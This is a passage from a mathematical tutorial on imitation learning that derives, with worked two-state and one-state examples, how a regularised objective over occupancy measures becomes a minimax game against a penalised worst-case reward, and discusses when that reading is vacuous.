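# Regularised imitation learning as optimisation against a worst-case reward

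## Imitation learning, occupancy measures and convex conjugates

Imitation learning trains an agent by giving it examples of behaviour to copy, such as a person's recorded driving or the moves of a slow planning algorithm. In the standard setting, which Ho and Ermon (2016) describe in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, the learner has only sample trajectories, cannot ask for more, and gets no reward signal. Reinforcement learning instead gives the agent a numerical reward for each step and usually no examples.

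Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* that, for a wide class of imitation objectives, the best imitator also maximises a reward. That reward is the worst one an imagined adversary could choose when its choice is penalised. Deriving this reward, which nobody specified, requires a change of variable from policies to occupancy measures, the convex conjugate, and a theorem about when a maximum and a minimum can be swapped.

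### Decision processes, experts and demonstrations

A Markov decision process is the usual model of acting step by step. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its discounted return is

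$$J(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ sum to one, so this is a weighted average of the reward per step, with more weight on early steps. Many authors, including Ho and Ermon, omit the factor $(1-\gamma)$, which changes only the scale. The state and action sets are finite in what follows.

Imitation learning keeps all of this except the reward $r$. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat text generation this way. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), the transition appends that token to the text, and the reward is missing. Demonstrations, which are recorded pairs of states and actions, replace the reward. The expert is whoever or whatever produced them, and $\pi_E$ denotes its policy.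 An expert need not be optimal, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, warn that a suboptimal one can pass its errors on to the learner. They also distinguish imitation proper, which learns how an expert acts, from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to learn why by recovering the reward that the expert was pursuing.

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to imitate, treats the demonstrations as a supervised learning problem, with the state as input and the expert's action as the label. It picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Sun and van der Schaar class the pre-training and supervised fine-tuning of language models as behavioural cloning. Its known weakness is compounding error. One mistake takes the learner to a state that the expert never visited, where further mistakes are likely. In the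 classical worst-case bound, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps. However, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a guarantee for deterministic experts, under the logarithmic loss, with no explicit dependence on the length of the task.

In adversarial imitation learning, the learner acts in the environment while a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. The learner trains by reinforcement learning to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator's output serves as the reward, which therefore changes during training. Ho and Ermon introduced the best-known version. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a language model that answers questions. A judge model estimates the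 probability that an answer came from the reference set, and this probability is the only task reward. A KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the initial one, stabilises training. On four-digit multiplication and two other tasks with checkable answers, the method matched training on the exact reward.

### Occupancy measures

In adversarial imitation the reward is at least visible. To see one in objectives that merely measure a distance to the expert, it helps to stop describing behaviour by its action probabilities. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state-action pair:

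$$\mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Milosevic and Scherf (2025) explain the occupancy measure $\mu$ in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* as averaging out time with a geometric distribution. If we run the policy, stop after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, and record the state and action at which we stopped, then $\mu$ is the distribution of the recorded pair. The expert's occupancy measure is $\mu_E$.

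Not every distribution over state-action pairs is the occupancy measure of some policy, because an agent cannot be in a state without having started there or arrived there. The exact condition is that $\mu \ge 0$ and, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) calls these the Bellman flow constraints. The left side is the time spent in $s$, and the right side adds up the ways of reaching $s$. Summing the constraints over all states shows that $\mu$ totals one. We write $K$ for the set of measures that satisfy them.

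A small example has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. The agent starts in A, and $\gamma = 1/2$. In A, the expert stays or moves with equal probability, and in B it always stays. Let $x$ be its total share of time in A. The start contributes $1/2$, and the only other way to be in A is to have stayed there, so $x = 1/2 + (1/2)(x/2)$, which gives $x = 2/3$. This is split evenly between the two actions. The last column below assumes a reward of 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A.

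| Policy | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move to B, then stay | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Move at every step | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Expert | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The returns come from multiplying each share by its reward and adding up. This works in general, since exchanging the sum over time for a sum over state-action pairs gives

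$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a) = \langle r,\mu\rangle.$$

Return is therefore linear in $\mu$ but not in the policy. In the example, moving out of A with probability 0 earns 0, and moving with probability 1 earns $1/2$. Moving with probability $1/2$ earns $1/3$ rather than the halfway value of $1/4$. Averaging the first two rows of the table instead gives the measure $(1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0)$, whose return is $1/4$. The expert and the agent that moves at every step behave quite differently but earn the same return under this reward, so a learner could tell them apart by comparing occupancy measures but not from returns alone.

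The policy can be recovered from its occupancy measure as $\pi(a|s) = \mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$. For the expert in A this gives $(1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2$, the fair coin. Ho and Ermon state that each feasible measure belongs to exactly one policy, though strictly this holds only for the states that the policy visits. The agent that always stays in A has the same occupancy measure whatever it would have done in B. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, note for the finite-horizon case that the policy can be chosen arbitrarily where a state has zero mass. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, choose actions uniformly in such states.

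The set $K$ is a convex polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies its corners with the deterministic policies. In the example, $K$ is a triangle whose corners are the first three rows of the table (there are four deterministic policies, but two never leave A and so share a corner). The expert lies on an edge, one third of the way from "move to B, then stay" to "always stay in A".

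### Convex functions and their conjugates

A function $F$ is convex when the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph, and concave when $-F$ is convex. Distances between occupancy measures are typically convex. They are also curved, and a curved function of $\mu$ is not the return of any fixed reward. The convex conjugate bridges this gap by describing a convex function through the straight lines that fit beneath it:

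$$F^{\ast}(h) = \sup_{\mu}\,\big(\langle h,\mu\rangle - F(\mu)\big).$$

Here $h$ is a slope, with one number for each state-action pair, and $F^{\ast}(h)$ is how far a line of that slope must drop before it fits under the graph of $F$. The definition immediately yields the Fenchel-Young inequality,

$$\langle h,\mu\rangle \le F(\mu) + F^{\ast}(h),$$

with equality exactly when $h$ is a slope of $F$ at $\mu$ (its gradient, if $F$ is smooth).

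One conjugate is easy to compute by hand. Consider a single state-action pair on which the expert spends a share $m$ of its time and the learner a share $x$, and let $F(x) = \tfrac12(x-m)^2$. To find $F^{\ast}(h)$, maximise $hx - \tfrac12(x-m)^2$ over $x$. The derivative is $h - (x-m)$, which vanishes at $x = m+h$, and substituting this back gives

$$F^{\ast}(h) = h(m+h) - \tfrac12h^2 = mh + \tfrac12h^2.$$

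The two sides of the Fenchel-Young inequality then differ by $\tfrac12(x-m-h)^2$, which is never negative and is zero only when $h = x-m$, the slope of $F$ at $x$.

The construction also runs backwards. If $F$ is convex, finite somewhere, never minus infinity and lower semicontinuous (its value at a point never exceeds the limit of its values nearby), then taking the conjugate twice returns $F$ itself, as Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, set out:

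$$F(\mu) = \sup_h\,\big(\langle h,\mu\rangle - F^{\ast}(h)\big).$$

In the example above, let the learner move to B at once, so that it spends $x = 1/2$ of its time on staying in B, against the expert's $m = 1/3$. The penalty $F(x)$ is $1/72$. The slope $h = 1/6$ gives $1/12 - 1/18 - 1/72 = 1/72$ as well, while $h = 0$ and $h = 1/3$ both give 0. (The set over which a supremum runs matters: Nachum and Dai show that the KL divergence has one conjugate over all functions and another over probability distributions.)

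This largely explains where the reward comes from. A slope $h$ assigns a number to every state-action pair, as a reward function does, so $\langle h,\mu\rangle$ is the return that a policy with occupancy $\mu$ would earn if $h$ were the reward. A convex distance to the expert is thus the supremum, over candidate rewards $h$, of this return minus $F^{\ast}(h)$. The learner tries to make that distance small, against an adversary that picks $h$ to attain the supremum.

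### When max and min change places

Such a contest is a zero-sum game. One player chooses $\mu$ to make a payoff $L(\mu,h)$ large, and the other chooses $h$ to make it small. Moving second is never a disadvantage, because the second player can react, so

$$\max_\mu\min_h L(\mu,h) \;\le\; \min_h\max_\mu L(\mu,h).$$

The inequality can be strict. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If they show their coins in turn, whoever goes second wins, so the left side is $-1$ and the right side is $+1$. If each player instead commits to a probability of showing heads, both sides equal 0. Randomising makes the sets of choices convex and the expected payoff linear in each player's choice.

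Minimax theorems turn this observation into general conditions. Husain and colleagues use Ky Fan's 1953 theorem. In the finite case, it is enough that both sets of choices are convex, that the maximising player's set is also closed and bounded, and that the payoff is concave and continuous in $\mu$ and convex in $h$. The polytope $K$ is convex, closed and bounded, and a payoff built from $\langle h,\mu\rangle$ is linear in $\mu$. The set of rewards can be unbounded. The theorem shows that the two values are equal, but it does not by itself guarantee that the minimising player has a best choice rather than a sequence of ever better ones. The change of variable matters here because the theorem would not apply directly to the game over policies, where return need not be concave in the action probabilities.

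### One objective for several problems

The general problem is to maximise $R(\mu)$ over $\mu$ in $K$, where $R$ is concave and upper semicontinuous (the condition above with signs reversed). Ordinary reinforcement learning is the case $R(\mu) = \langle r,\mu\rangle$. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards random actions, also fits, because policy entropy is a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure. This is a lemma of Ho and Ermon, restated in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026). In the two-state example, all three corners have entropy zero, while the expert, which chooses its action by coin toss for two thirds of its discounted time, has entropy $\tfrac23\log 2$, or about 0.46.

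Imitation is the case $R(\mu) = -D(\mu,\mu_E)$, where $D$ is a distance that is convex in $\mu$. One choice is the squared distance computed above, which Zahavy and colleagues list as the objective of early apprenticeship learning, an older name for imitation. Minimising a distance is more practical than requiring an exact match. Ho and Ermon point out that with finitely many demonstrations in a large environment, most entries of the estimated $\mu_E$ are exactly zero, so an exact match would forbid the learner from taking any action missing from the data. The estimate may also violate the flow constraints. The distance objective makes sense whether or not the expert is realisable, meaning that some policy of the learner reproduces $\mu_E$ exactly. The objective can also include an entropy bonus or a reward, since a sum of concave functions is concave.

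This formulation does not directly cover the logarithmic loss of behavioural cloning, which depends on $\mu$ through the ratio $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$ and is not in general concave in $\mu$. Concavity in $\mu$ also does not make training easy. Milosevic and Scherf stress that the map from a neural network's parameters to its occupancy measure is highly non-convex, so in practice algorithms search for local optima.

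For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal, but a concave objective can have its only optimum away from the corners. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that, for some of these objectives, no single reward has exactly the same set of solutions. In the two-state example, the coin-tossing expert lies partway along an edge. A linear function that reaches its maximum there is constant on that edge, so any reward that makes the expert optimal also makes "always stay in A" and "move to B, then stay" optimal.

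## How a regularised objective becomes a game against a worst-case reward

No single reward can replace a curved objective in general. The set of all rewards can, provided that each one carries a price, and this is the main result of Husain and colleagues. Let $R$ be a concave, upper semicontinuous objective, and let

$$\mathrm{RL}(r') = \max_{\mu\in K}\,\langle r',\mu\rangle$$

be the best return that any policy can achieve under a reward $r'$. Their Theorem 1 is the identity

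$$\sup_{\mu\in K} R(\mu) \;=\; \inf_{r'}\Big[\mathrm{RL}(r') + (-R)^{\ast}(-r')\Big].$$

The left side need not include a reward. On the right, an adversary picks a reward $r'$ to make the bracket small. A reward under which even the best policy earns little lowers the first term, but it can raise the second term, the adversary's penalty. For instance, setting every reward to $-100$ lowers the best achievable return to $-100$, but the penalty is then at least $100 + R(\mu)$ for every $\mu$ in $K$, so the adversary gains nothing.

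### The proof

Since $-R$ is convex and lower semicontinuous, taking its conjugate twice returns it:

$$-R(\mu) = \sup_h\big(\langle h,\mu\rangle - (-R)^{\ast}(h)\big).$$

Now reverse the signs on both sides and rename $h$ as $-r'$. The renaming is harmless because the negative of a reward function is also a reward function. The result is

$$R(\mu) = \inf_{r'}\big(\langle r',\mu\rangle + (-R)^{\ast}(-r')\big).$$

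Whatever policy we fix, $R(\mu)$ is therefore the lowest total of return and penalty that an adversary can force on it. The learner picks $\mu$ to make this lowest total as high as possible:

$$\sup_{\mu\in K} R(\mu) = \sup_{\mu\in K}\,\inf_{r'}\big(\langle r',\mu\rangle + (-R)^{\ast}(-r')\big).$$

The payoff is linear in $\mu$ and convex in $r'$, so we can swap the supremum and the infimum by Ky Fan's theorem. The penalty does not depend on $\mu$, so the inner supremum over $\mu$ applies only to $\langle r',\mu\rangle$ and equals $\mathrm{RL}(r')$, which completes the proof.

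Half of the identity needs no minimax theorem. The Fenchel-Young inequality gives, for every $\mu$ in $K$ and every $r'$,

$$R(\mu) \;\le\; \langle r',\mu\rangle + (-R)^{\ast}(-r') \;\le\; \mathrm{RL}(r') + (-R)^{\ast}(-r').$$

So every reward gives an upper bound on the objective's maximum. By Ky Fan's theorem, the lowest of these bounds equals that maximum.

Zahavy and colleagues obtained the same game in the same year with the signs reversed, so the learner minimises a convex function and the adversary sets costs. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) also changes variables from policies to occupancy measures, for imitation from a fixed dataset.

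### The learned policy is a best reply

Let $\mu^{\ast}$ maximise $R$ over $K$, and suppose that some reward $r^{\ast}$ attains the infimum. This $r^{\ast}$ is the worst-case reward. Theorem 2 of Husain and colleagues is that $\mu^{\ast}$ maximises ordinary return under $r^{\ast}$. The proof takes two lines. Theorem 1 and the Fenchel-Young inequality give

$$\mathrm{RL}(r^{\ast}) + (-R)^{\ast}(-r^{\ast}) \;=\; R(\mu^{\ast}) \;\le\; \langle r^{\ast},\mu^{\ast}\rangle + (-R)^{\ast}(-r^{\ast}).$$

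Cancelling the penalty leaves $\mathrm{RL}(r^{\ast}) \le \langle r^{\ast},\mu^{\ast}\rangle$. No policy can earn more than $\mathrm{RL}(r^{\ast})$, so the two are equal.

The argument also shows how to find $r^{\ast}$. The Fenchel-Young inequality holds with equality here, so $r^{\ast}$ must be a subgradient of $R$ at $\mu^{\ast}$. If $R$ is smooth, the worst-case reward is the gradient of the objective at the solution. Brekelmans and colleagues apply the same condition to policies that are not optimal, finding the worst-case reward for any fixed policy by differentiating the regulariser at that policy.

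### Imitation: the expert's shortfall plus a charge

For imitation, $R(\mu) = -D(\mu,\mu_E)$, and the penalty has a part that is easy to recognise. Apply the Fenchel-Young inequality to $D(\cdot,\mu_E)$ at the point $\mu_E$ with slope $-r'$. Since $D(\mu_E,\mu_E) = 0$,

$$-\langle r',\mu_E\rangle \;\le\; (-R)^{\ast}(-r').$$

The penalty is thus never smaller than minus the expert's return. Call the excess the charge for $r'$:

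$$c(r') = (-R)^{\ast}(-r') + \langle r',\mu_E\rangle \;\ge\; 0.$$

Substituting this into Theorem 1 gives

$$-\min_{\mu\in K} D(\mu,\mu_E) \;=\; \inf_{r'}\Big[\underbrace{\mathrm{RL}(r') - \langle r',\mu_E\rangle}_{\text{expert's shortfall}} + \underbrace{c(r')}_{\text{charge}}\Big].$$

The expert's shortfall is the amount by which the best policy outperforms the expert under $r'$. The adversary therefore chooses a reward under which the expert does well compared with every policy available to the learner, and it incurs a penalty for that choice. The zero reward never incurs a penalty, because $\mu_E$ minimises the distance to itself, so zero is a subgradient of the distance at $\mu_E$.

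If the expert is realisable, its occupancy measure is among those in the maximum, so the shortfall cannot be negative. Both terms are then at least zero, and the zero reward makes both zero, so the value of the game is zero. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes the standard theory of online imitation this way, with the expert's policy as the solution and a loss of zero at the saddle point (the pair of choices where neither player gains by changing its own). It adds an exploration bonus so that the solution differs from the expert. If the expert is not realisable, the adversary may find a reward under which the expert beats every available policy, which makes the value negative.

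This split is older than the general theorem. Ho and Ermon began with inverse reinforcement learning, in which the program searches for a cost that makes the expert look better than other policies, and a regulariser $\psi$ discourages extreme costs. With costs written as negative rewards, they optimise the expert's shortfall plus $\psi$, apart from an entropy bonus in the learner's return. They showed that learning a policy from the resulting cost amounts to minimising a distance, the conjugate $\psi^{\ast}$ evaluated at the difference between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures. Husain and colleagues instead start from a distance and derive the penalty on each reward, and their objective need not involve an expert.

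Fixing the learner's policy instead of maximising over it gives the form that is most useful below:

$$D(\mu,\mu_E) = \sup_{r'}\Big[\langle r',\mu_E\rangle - \langle r',\mu\rangle - c(r')\Big].$$

The first two terms together are the imitation gap, the expert's return minus the learner's. The distance to the expert is therefore the maximum, over all rewards, of the imitation gap minus the penalty on the reward.

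### An example with one state and two actions

Suppose there is a single state, and the expert takes the first action with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. An occupancy measure is then a probability distribution over the two actions. Let the distance be the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\mu,\mu_E) = \sum\mu\log(\mu/\mu_E)$.

To compute the penalty we need the distance for measures that do not sum to one as well. The usual extension adds $\sum(\mu_E-\mu)$, which vanishes for probability distributions. For each action we maximise $h\mu - \mu\log(\mu/\mu_E) + \mu - \mu_E$. The derivative vanishes at $\mu = \mu_E e^{h}$, where the value is $\mu_E(e^{h}-1)$. Summing and putting $h = -r'$ gives the penalty that Husain and colleagues report,

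$$(-R)^{\ast}(-r') = \sum \mu_E\,e^{-r'} - 1,$$

and hence the charge $c(r') = \sum\mu_E\,(e^{-r'} - 1 + r')$. (One line of their appendix omits the exponential, evidently a misprint.) Low rewards for actions that the expert takes often are expensive, and the expense grows exponentially.

Now let the learner choose both actions equally often. The gradient rule gives the adversary's reply as $\log(\mu_E/\mu)$, which is $\log 1.4 = 0.336$ for the first action and $\log 0.6 = -0.511$ for the second. The learner earns the average, $-0.087$. The penalty is $0.7/1.4 + 0.3/0.6 - 1 = 0$, so the adversary's total is also $-0.087$, which is minus the KL divergence, as it should be. Scaling this reward up or down makes it less effective:

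| Reward for the two actions | Imitation gap | Charge | Gap minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.168, −0.255 | 0.085 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
| 0.336, −0.511 | 0.169 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| 0.673, −1.022 | 0.339 | 0.355 | −0.016 |

Doubling the reward doubles the gap but more than quadruples the charge.

The reward in the third row is the worst one for a learner that picks each action with equal probability. It does not solve the game, because the learner's best response is always to take the first action, which earns 0.336. At the solution, the learner matches the expert exactly, $\log(\mu_E/\mu)$ is zero for both actions, and zero reward is optimal for the adversary.

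### The shape of the worst-case reward

A zero reward is a strange thing to be optimal for, and Husain and colleagues prove a result that shows how general the oddity is. It starts from the linear programming form of reinforcement learning. Let $V$ assign a number to each state, and require

$$V(s) \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]\quad\text{for all } s,a.$$

The best achievable return under $r$ is the smallest value of $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s)]$ among all $V$ that satisfy this requirement, and the optimal value function, which gives the best discounted total of rewards from each state onwards, attains it. Putting this expression in place of $\mathrm{RL}(r')$ in Theorem 1 gives their Theorem 3:

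$$\sup_{\mu\in K}R(\mu) = \inf_{V,\,r}\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s)] + (-R)^{\ast}(-r)\Big]\quad\text{subject to the same requirement.}$$

For a given $V$, the requirement is a ceiling on the reward. Solving it for $r$ shows that the ceiling is

$$r_V(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a].$$

Suppose $(-R)^{\ast}$ is increasing, meaning that raising its argument anywhere never lowers its value. Then the penalty $(-R)^{\ast}(-r)$ never increases as $r$ rises, so the adversary loses nothing by raising the reward to the ceiling. Their Lemma 1 states that, under this condition, the adversary has an optimal reward of the form $r_V$. The adversary's problem therefore reduces to an unconstrained search over $V$.

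The condition concerns the value of $R$ on measures with negative entries, which no policy can produce. If $R$ is minus infinity for all such measures, the supremum that defines $(-R)^{\ast}(h)$ runs only over non-negative $\mu$, so raising $h$ cannot lower it. The KL penalty above is increasing for this reason. Husain and colleagues point out that one can always make the penalty increasing by setting $R$ to minus infinity outside the probability measures. This leaves the left side of Theorem 1 unchanged, since $K$ contains only probability measures, but it changes the penalty. For the KL divergence the penalty becomes $\log\sum\mu_E e^{-r'}$, and adding a constant to every reward then leaves the game's objective unchanged.

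The squared distance $\tfrac12\lVert\mu-\mu_E\rVert^2$, defined for all vectors, violates the condition. An example is the earlier two-state problem, where the learner starts in A and $\gamma = 1/2$, with an expert that started in B and always stayed there. The learner comes closest to the expert by moving to B at once and staying. The gradient rule then makes the worst-case reward $\mu_E - \mu^{\ast}$, which is $-1/2$ for moving out of A, $1/2$ for staying in B and 0 otherwise. A learner that moves at every step earns $-1/3$ under this reward, while the other two corner policies earn 0. If we define the distance only for vectors without negative entries, the adversary can raise the reward for moving out of B from 0 to 1 without penalty, because the solution never uses that action. The new reward has the form $r_V$, with $V(A) = 0$ and $V(B) = 1$, and all three corner policies earn 0.

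### Every policy earns the same

That tie is not a coincidence. For any $\mu$ in $K$,

$$\langle r_V,\mu\rangle = \sum_s V(s)\Big[\sum_a\mu(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,\mu(s',a')\Big] = (1-\gamma)\sum_s p_0(s)\,V(s).$$

The last step uses the flow constraints, which make the bracket equal to $(1-\gamma)p_0(s)$ for every policy. One can also see this along a single trajectory, where the agent's discounted rewards are on average $V(s_0) - \gamma V(s_1)$, then $\gamma V(s_1) - \gamma^2V(s_2)$, and so on. All terms cancel except $V(s_0)$, which the agent does not control.

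A second version of the two-state example has a worst-case reward that is far from zero. The expert tosses a fair coin at every step and is equally likely to start in A or in B, so it spends a quarter of its time on each state-action pair. The learner always starts in A and cannot reproduce this, since an agent that spends only half its time in A must leave at once and never return. Minimising the KL divergence gives the following:

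| Pair | Expert | Learner | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.250 | 0.277 | −0.102 |
| A, move | 0.250 | 0.421 | −0.522 |
| B, stay | 0.250 | 0.182 | 0.317 |
| B, move | 0.250 | 0.120 | 0.737 |

Although the reward is positive in B, where the learner spends too little time, and negative in A, going to B does not raise the learner's return. The reward equals $r_V$ with $V(A) = -0.205$ and $V(B) = 0.634$, and the learner in the table earns $-0.102$, as do the agent that never leaves A, the agent that moves once and stays, and the agent that moves at every step. Only the expert does better, at 0.107, because it has a different starting point.

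### Is the reading empty?

Husain and colleagues use this identity only as a step in the proof of Lemma 1, but it makes Theorem 2 much less significant. Every policy is optimal for the zero reward, so the result they call striking, that a policy learned for some other purpose is always optimal for some reward in the sense of utility theory, holds trivially. Specifying the reward as $r^{\ast}$ adds nothing if $r^{\ast} = r_V$, since every policy is then optimal for $r^{\ast}$ too. One could fairly conclude that the worst-case reading is empty.

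Choosing a different $r^{\ast}$ rarely avoids the problem. Any reward that made the coin-tossing expert optimal was constant along its edge of $K$. Similarly, if a reward's return is maximised at a point in the interior of $K$ (relative to the flow constraints), the return is the same on all of $K$. So whenever the solution gives every state-action pair positive probability, all policies have the same return under every optimal reward, whether or not Lemma 1 applies. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that solving for the adversary's optimal reward and then running reinforcement learning on it does not in general recover the solution.

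Their algorithm instead updates the reward every round. The adversary chooses a reward in response to the average of the learner's past occupancy measures, the learner best-responds to that reward, and the algorithm outputs the average over all rounds. The output's error is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets (how much worse each did than with its best fixed choice in hindsight). For suitable methods, this sum shrinks like one over the square root of the number of rounds. In the one-state example, suppose the learner first tries each action once. After that, the reward $\log(\mu_E/\mu)$ favours the first action whenever its share so far is below 0.7, and the second whenever it is above. The learner's choices are 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1. Although each choice is deterministic, the first action's share after ten rounds is exactly 0.7, the same as the expert's.

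In *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) describe the same dependence as a game among a large crowd. The reward for each action is the gradient of the objective at the crowd's occupancy measure, which no individual is big enough to change. A policy solves the original problem if and only if nobody gains by deviating from a crowd that follows it. In the two-action example, an individual who switches to always taking the first action gains 0.424 if the crowd splits evenly and nothing if it splits 0.7 to 0.3.

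Every policy may be a best reply to $r^{\ast}$, but the learned policy is one of the few for which $r^{\ast}$ is also the worst reward. Similarly, in matching pennies, every strategy wins half the time against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, but tossing a fair coin is the only strategy that an opponent cannot exploit. Brekelmans and colleagues relate the tie between policies to this property of equilibria. They check it numerically for a single decision with a KL penalty and find that the adversary's modified reward is equal across actions for the optimal policy but not for a suboptimal one. Someone who knows the penalty can also recover the policy from $r^{\ast}$. For the KL divergence, the gradient rule inverts to $\mu^{\ast} = \mu_E\,e^{-r^{\ast}}$, which turns the last column of the table above back into the learner's column.

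Stated as a guarantee, the formula for a fixed policy says that for every reward $r'$,

$$\langle r',\mu_E\rangle - \langle r',\mu\rangle \;\le\; D(\mu,\mu_E) + c(r').$$

Here $D(\mu,\mu_E)$ is the smallest constant for which the guarantee holds for every reward, and the learned policy minimises this constant. If $D$ is strictly convex in $\mu$, this policy is unique. For the learner that tosses a fair coin in the one-state example, a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second has a charge of 0.258, so the guarantee limits the imitation gap to 0.345, compared with an actual gap of 0.2.

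The reward $r^{\ast}$ is still useful for certifying a lower bound on the KL divergence to the expert. In the two-state example, its penalty is zero and every policy earns $-0.102$ under it, so by the ceiling derived from Fenchel-Young, no policy can bring the divergence below 0.102. The ceiling is easy to verify here because every policy earns the same reward. With a realisable expert, the certificate tells us nothing new, because it only confirms that the divergence cannot be negative.

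I would therefore grant the objection against Theorem 2 taken alone and reject it for the game as a whole.

Even then, the defence is modest. The guarantee is algebraically the same as the distance, so it doesn't change the policy learned by minimising that distance. It does convert the distance into a bound on lost return, with a stated penalty for each reward. How useful the bound is depends on the size of the penalty for the rewards that matter.

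### Assumptions, and what neural networks break

The derivation needs $R$ to be concave and upper semicontinuous. Otherwise, taking the conjugate twice gives the smallest concave, upper semicontinuous function that lies above $R$, and the right side of Theorem 1 may exceed the left. Zahavy and colleagues note that the game can still be solved in that case, and that its value bounds the optimum from one side while the objective's value at the policy found bounds it from the other.

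$K$ is automatically compact when the state and action sets are finite. Ho and Ermon restrict their theory to finite sets to avoid the issue, although their experiments use continuous ones. Husain and colleagues allow infinite sets and assert compactness without proof, but it may not hold if the adversary can choose any bounded measurable reward. For example, suppose there is one state, actions lie between 0 and 1, and the $n$th policy in a sequence always chooses action $1/n$. There is no policy to which this sequence converges in expected reward for every such reward function. One way to repair this is to restrict the adversary to continuous rewards on a compact set and require suitably continuous transitions.

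Theorem 2 also assumes that a worst-case reward exists, which the minimax theorem does not guarantee. In the one-state example, if the learner always takes the first action, the adversary can keep doing better by raising the reward for the second action, so it has no best choice. Even when a worst-case reward $r^{\ast}$ exists, it may not be unique. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019), which studies linear systems with quadratic costs, adds a strongly convex penalty on the cost parameters partly to make the saddle point unique.

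Practical systems use neural networks for both players. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restricts the costs and policies in Ho and Ermon's game to those the networks can express, and the two restrictions have different effects.

The equality in Theorem 1 can fail when the policy class is limited, because the occupancy measures that a network can produce may not form a convex set. If the learner in the one-state example must always take the first action or always take the second, its best choice is the first, which gives a KL divergence of 0.357. The left side is then $-0.357$, while the right side is still 0. Theorem 2 also fails. The worst-case rewards for this learner are higher for the second action, so always taking the first is not a best reply to them. Mixing several trained policies, by choosing one at random at the start of each episode, restores convexity, and the averaging in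 Zahavy and colleagues' algorithm amounts to this. Training can also succeed when the problem is non-convex in the parameters. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) cites earlier work in which gradient ascent on the policy reaches a global optimum of such problems under certain conditions.

A limited reward class weakens the adversary. The infimum then runs over fewer rewards, so the measured distance is at most the true one, and an imperfect imitation can look perfect. If the reward network could not distinguish the two actions in the example, every policy would have a measured distance of zero. Ho and Ermon make this criticism of early apprenticeship learning, whose rewards were combinations of a few hand-chosen features. They argue that a policy can do well on every reward in the class without acting like the expert, unless the class contains a reward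 that explains the expert's behaviour. If the reward class is convex, the minimax argument still holds, with a smaller distance in place of the original. However, the functions that a neural network can represent are generally not a convex set, and partway through training the network does not yet represent even the worst reward in its own class.

The inequality that bounds the imitation gap still holds for any policy, even if the policy class is not convex or the game has not been solved. It does require $D(\mu,\mu_E)$ to be the true distance rather than a discriminator's estimate of it.

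## How the distance to the expert limits the adversary

The choice of distance determines the adversary's penalty for each reward. Most methods use a distance from one of two families. An f-divergence compares the two occupancy measures through their ratio at each state-action pair and assigns a penalty to each reward. With an integral probability metric, the adversary can use any reward in a fixed class without penalty, but no reward outside it.

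### Prices set by f-divergences

Let $f$ be a convex function of $t \ge 0$ with $f(1) = 0$. The f-divergence between learner and expert is

$$D_f(\mu,\mu_E) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_E\, f\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\mu_E}\right).$$

We can take $f$ to be flat at 1, because adding a multiple of $t-1$ changes nothing when both measures sum to one. The conjugate splits into a separate problem for each state-action pair. With $t = \mu/\mu_E$, the quantity to maximise is $\mu_E\,(ht - f(t))$, and its maximum is $\mu_E f^{\ast}(h)$. Setting $h = -r'$ gives the penalty, and adding the expert's return gives the charge:

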